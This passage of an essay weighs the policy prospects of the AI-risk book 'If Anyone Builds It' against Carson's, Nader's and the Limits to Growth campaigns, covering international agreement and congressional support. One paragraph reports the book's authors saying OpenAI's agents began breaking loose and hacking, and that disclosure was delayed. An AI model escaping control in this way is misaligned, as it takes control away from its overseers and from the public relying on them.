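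Carson and Nader also asked for things that an ordinary agency could do. Carson wrote that she wasn't arguing for a complete end to chemical insecticides, and Nader wanted federal safety standards. *The Limits to Growth* asked the whole world to change its economic aims. *If Anyone Builds It* asks for less, since people could keep most of the AI they now use, but its remedy still has to cover every country. The United States could make its own cars safer without other countries' agreement, but if it alone halted AI, China could carry on. According to Casar, some in the industry gave that reason for opposing a domestic pause. Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme to control" AI matters so much for the book's prospects because the remedy depends on international agreement.

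The two authors who changed government policy had the support of government scientists or a determined senator. Kennedy's advisers largely backed Carson against the chemical industry, whereas many leading economists dismissed *The Limits to Growth*. No government body has endorsed the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It*, and AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

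The AI industry's behavior may be starting to help the AI books, as General Motors' behavior helped Ralph Nader's book on car safety when the company was found to have hired detectives to investigate him. Yudkowsky and Soares say that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, that the company didn't disclose the hacking until the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcement had implied. A congressional hearing on that delay could help AI safety in the same way, without anyone having to believe that everyone will die.

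Most obviously, the book lacks a supporter in Congress with the powers Ribicoff had. He chaired the subcommittee that heard both Carson and Nader, so he could call witnesses, demand documents and keep a subject in the news for months. Sherman spent 2026 in the minority, where he could hold up a copy of the book but couldn't bring his bill to a vote. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which could do what Ribicoff's subcommittee did. In September some House members were complaining that it would intrude on their own committees, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, hadn't decided whether to create one.
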